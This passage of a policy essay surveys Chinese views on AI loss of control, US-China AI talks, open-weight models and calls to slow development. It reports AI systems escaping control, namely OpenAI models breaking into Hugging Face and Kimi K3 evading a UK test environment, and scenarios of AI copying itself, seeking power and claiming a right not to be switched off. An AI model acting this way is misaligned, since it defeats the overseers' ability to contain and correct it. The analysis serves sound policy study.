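Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before that. In September 2024 they published an AI safety framework as guidance, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as the first time China included an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with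 people for control. Six months earlier, in their Beijing red lines, the scientists had sought to prohibit two of those steps, self-copying and power-seeking, which the regulators listed only as risks.

The second version, from September 2025, describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources and seeks power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Later, but before the events of 2026, a scholar explained in an expert interpretation on the regulator's website that the principle guards against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

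Regulators have begun to write rules for existing products. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents must get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper actions, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, which is a much smaller problem than an AI competing with humanity, but one that regulators can address. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, though China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

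Officials use "control" in different senses. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. A chatbot that criticizes the Party is out of control in that sense, but it poses no danger to human survival. When officials promise "safe and controllable" AI, they may have either danger in mind, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

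In mid-November 2026, Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals in conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies China's AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

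It is less clear whether the Qiushi article signals a change of policy. Qiushi is the Party's main theoretical journal, and its editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership found the subject unacceptable. The article also came four days before President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But jacquesthibs points out that readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. Most of its content had already appeared in the 2025 framework and the interpretation of that framework. The article probably shows that an existing worry has become respectable at a higher level. A change of policy would appear in rules, such as a capability threshold above which a Chinese company had to stop and submit a model for testing.

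Loss of control is a problem for Chinese models as well as American ones, although party writers have been inclined to treat it as an American failing. Zhong argued in July that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and cited the OpenAI incident as proof. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though the consequences differed from those of the OpenAI incident.

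### Tool, partner or fellow being

These writers all want AI to serve people, but they differ on what AI is or may become, and therefore on what the people-centered principle requires. In the interview that Tracking People's Daily translated, Tang Shiqi said that whatever happens, AI "can only be a tool of humans". Party journals often say the same. In the Qiushi commentary *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), Wen Ping (2026) draws on Marx to argue that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people. A month earlier, in a sister journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* that AI is "materialized labor" and an extension of human intelligence. Wen's commentary has an almost identical sentence, which suggests a stock formula.

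The best argument for this view concerns responsibility. Qiushi's website commentator (2026) writes in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* that a machine can help people analyze and compare, but cannot decide for them what is fair or take responsibility in their place. If a court or hospital could blame its software, nobody would answer for the harm.

The tool view is less convincing as a description of AI. Tang himself observed that AI already takes part in some decisions and may behave in ways its developers did not design, so his sentence works better as a rule about how people should treat AI. Yang does describe AI as having no independent consciousness or moral judgment, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang may be right about consciousness, but a system without it can still escape from a test. By November, Qiushi was warning its readers about AI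 with goals of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool.

Xue prefers the word "partner". He told People's Daily that people are not AI's masters and that AI must never become theirs. When the interviewer suggested that a partner would be an agent in its own right, Xue conceded that this would probably be disputed but said that humanity must keep ultimate control. This partnership is unequal and in practice close to Tang's position, because a person who can always overrule or switch off a partner is in an important sense its master.

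Zeng's hope for coexistence goes further. Zeng and colleagues see no good reason why a superintelligence would "stay with conventional human values", and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. They think people would also have to revise their own values and work out shared ones with AI. At the World Peace Forum, Zeng sounded much closer to Tang, describing AI as a tool that assists people and never decides for them. The two positions are consistent if they apply to different stages of AI development, and in their 2025 paper Zeng and colleagues do reserve joint design of values for AI that has reached at least human level. "Coexistence" also has a milder official use. The editors who published Yang's article introduced it with a hope for harmonious coexistence between people and machines, and clearly did not mean that AI should have rights.

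The three readings are compatible for the systems in use today, since Tang, Xue and Zeng could all accept the May 2026 rule that users keep the final decision. They differ over a superintelligence that does not want to be switched off. For Tang, switching it off raises no question about the machine's own interests. Xue's ultimate control also requires that people be able to switch it off. Zeng and colleagues want people to keep the final decision as well, but a right to exist for the AI would limit when people could switch it off. Human rights have limits in emergencies, so that right and human control might be reconciled in principle. The harder problem is that Zeng doubts people could enforce their decision against something far more intelligent, which is why the plan relies on the AI wanting to cooperate. If that doubt is justified, people can meet Xue's condition only by not building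 such a system.

Yang and Zeng also disagree on a question that must be settled before superintelligence arrives. Yang writes that people really want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not a separate mind. Zeng wants engineers to start giving AI a sense of self now, because it may be too late once the system is stronger than they are.

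## Working with the United States, open models and calls to slow down

China cannot keep AI under human control by itself, because American companies build many of the most capable models. Chinese experts therefore face three practical questions: how far China and the United States can work together, whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, and whether anyone should slow down AI development. They argue with foreign critics about all three, and they also disagree with each other about slowing down.

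### Cooperation with the United States

From October 2019, four years before the Initiative appeared, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was president of the Brookings Institution, helped lead unofficial talks on military AI between Chinese and American experts. Fu and Allen (2020) each described the results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Fu thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was out of reach and militarization "all but inevitable". She wanted states to apply existing international law to AI weapons and to settle how much human involvement their use requires. The Chinese participants proposed a five-level scale of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify the commander's role. Both teams agreed that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight, though Allen cautioned that the teams did not necessarily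 speak for their governments.

The talks continued. Fu's center at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has held 14 rounds with Brookings, according to its 2026 report on AI in the two countries, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology. This work on definitions matters because Chinese officials alone use "control" in at least two senses.

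Fu (2025) made her wider case in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She sorts Chinese concerns about AI safety into risks from present uses, risks from future development, and interference from geopolitics. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that China and the United States, working with the rest of humanity, should be able to keep AI under control. But if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

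Fu treats rivalry as a safety risk in its own right, which is a good point. A government that expects an attack has reasons to deploy AI before testing it properly and to hide its failures. Fu also argues that the United States leads in frontier innovation and China in putting AI to use, so combining the two would be the best path to safe AI. That is less convincing, because the combination would also make AI improve and spread faster.

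She was not hopeful, telling the Paris panel that "many are not optimistic about US-China AI collaboration", as Zhao quotes her in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*. In her article she blames American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation".

Foreign safety institutes also needed to know whom in China to talk to. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu said in Paris that China had no single institute because it had set up, with government support, a network that everyone could join. The next day Xue Lan chaired the network's event in the city. Xue said the network represented China in dealings with foreign safety institutes, according to Zhan Zhao's report for Guangming Online, which lists Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the members. Andrew Yao, the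 event's main speaker, thought cooperation on AI safety already had a good foundation. However, such an open network may leave no single body responsible for a Chinese test result.

By 2026, Xue expected talks between China and the United States to begin with a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of risks from frontier models. He writes in his October essay that agreements between great powers have often become the foundation of global governance. Because notification is a technical matter, he thought it could build a minimum of trust before the two sides took up harder subjects such as managing their competition. The plan fits awkwardly with his view that a technological lead should not become a lead in governance, since two countries would settle the most dangerous questions before other countries had a say.

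Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, thinks China and the United States could set up a notification system for AI incidents without first building trust. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says such a system requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he lists what the two governments would have to agree on, including which departments are responsible and which incidents require notification.

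### What the talks of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The last official round had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

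ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to the new name. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

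The channel is narrower than the mechanism Xue described. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can break into well-defended networks. There is no incident to report yet, but there is certainly a risk. Under Xue's mechanism, the company's government might have to warn its main rival about a capability it would rather keep secret. Any serious negotiation would have to settle whether such warnings are required.

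A channel also helps only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the proposal gave no role to private companies, which would probably be the first to know of an incident.

China's government wants more than a hotline with the United States. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The two governments already differed in the earlier round of talks, when China treated AI partly as a way to steady the whole relationship and Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, according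 to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

At the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The clearest result concerned military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second rule differs from the first because it would permit autonomy in minor actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained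 how the understanding will work. The scale of autonomy that Fu described in 2020 could help make it more specific.

### Suspicion on both sides

American doubts are mostly about losing time and technology to China. Trump argues that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models from their output. China called the accusation groundless. Even some Americans who favor talks want to limit them strictly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two countries only exchange technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and exclude export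 controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks.

Chinese writers reply that Washington destroyed the trust it says is missing. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, objects that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accuses American companies and politicians of "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators also predict that more controls will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, Beijing has less reason to insist that controls be removed before it cooperates.

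Events in November were a small test of the Chinese argument. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Xi met Trump anyway and, by Bessent's account, reached the understanding on military AI. So export controls do not prevent every agreement, though they may prevent one that requires either side to reveal something valuable.

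If China used the incident channel to warn Washington of a serious failure at a Chinese company before the press found out, it would be much harder to maintain that Beijing only wants to gain time. A similar American warning would be equally good evidence against the Chinese suspicion that Washington uses safety as a pretext for containing China.

### Open models

In Paris, Fu defended open models in a public disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* quotes her as saying that open source offers "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". Bengio answered that open source also lets criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek,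 the Chinese AI assistant, than in ChatGPT.

In her own article, Fu gives substantially the same account as the BBC, and also admits that open source carries risks. The two accounts differ in tone. The BBC reports that Fu joked that Bengio's report was "very, very long" and that she had not finished it, while Fu writes that the report received much attention in China and that one line was thought-provoking.

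Bengio and Fu could both be right, since a model can be easy to inspect and easy to misuse. Fu's argument works best for ordinary software, where a programmer can read the code, find an error and publish a correction. An open-weight model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code. Outsiders still benefit from being able to test the model without the company's permission and study its inner workings. But a correction protects only those who install it, and an attacker will keep the old version.

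The Straits Times reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. This is good evidence that open models can help defenders. It does not quite support Fu's argument that openness exposes a model's own faults, because GLM-5.2 helped trace what other models had done. An American company could have offered much the same help without publishing any weights, by relaxing its restrictions for verified defenders. And as Bengio feared, a model that anyone can use to analyze an attack may also help people plan one.

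Outsiders learned something important about a Chinese model when Kimi K3 evaded the British test environment in August, and Fu would hope for them to learn such things. But institutes can also arrange to test closed models, so the case does not show that the model had to be open for outsiders to learn this.

The two governments are less divided over openness itself than the Paris exchange might suggest, because each seems to fear the other's models whether or not the weights are public. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China. Two months later he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in turn that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

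Researchers could settle much of this by measuring how many serious faults outsiders find in open and closed models, how many users install the corrections, and how often attackers use open models after removing the safeguards. The answer probably also depends on what a model can do. Fu's case is strong for a fairly weak model. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single misuse could outweigh any number of repaired faults, and the release delays proposed in the London statement would make more sense than a general verdict on openness.

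### Slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. According to ABC News, China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

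Those replies are partly persuasive against Amodei's plan, because if both countries slow down while one also withholds chips, the country that is behind will probably stay behind. But they do not address whether both countries should slow down on equal terms. Beijing was also not rejecting an offer from the American government, since Trump opposed stricter regulation too.

Chen published an essay the day after Amodei's. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats that make it easier to steal sensitive information. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. These priorities fit his office and do not prove that the government dismisses the risk of losing control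 of AI, which its own safety framework describes.

Whether experts favor slowing down depends largely on which dangers they worry about. Chen worries most about people using AI against China, and slower Chinese development might leave the country less able to defend itself. Xue and Zeng Yi also worry about an AI that nobody controls, which a Chinese laboratory could build as easily as an American one. Slowing down, or at least stopping at a certain point, makes sense as a response to that danger.

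Xue raised the idea of a pause in the July interview that Pekingnology translated, saying that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he gave no direct answer and talked instead about the self-improving AI he wants to rule out, saying that nobody could know how capable it might become. His condition that engineers stay involved limits only one kind of development, so it is much narrower than a general slowdown. In his October essay he cited Amodei's fear of losing control as a sign of growing international concern, without repeating the state media's attack or endorsing the proposal. Zeng is closer to Amodei on this point, having said in January that it was better to slow down a little than to rush.

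A proposal to put the same limit on both countries, with no chip controls attached, could test Beijing's objection. For example, both could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without engineers' approval. If China still refused, fear of containment could not be the whole reason. Such a limit would also require information that only the companies have, such as how much of their research is already done by AI alone. The two governments could exchange this information through Xue's notification mechanism.

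Xue is the only one of these speakers with an entry under every question. An empty cell is not evidence of support or opposition.

| Speaker | Working with the United States | Open models | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Necessary to keep AI under control; blames American restrictions for the lack of trust | In favor, because faults are easier to find | |
| Xue Lan | In favor, starting with notification of frontier-model risks | In favor, as a basis for training other countries | AI must not improve itself without human engineers |
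| Zeng Yi | In favor, including on existential risk | | Better to slow down a little than to rush |
| Wang Yi | In favor, including joint work on global rules | | |
| Chen Yixin | | | Calls for stronger AI security |
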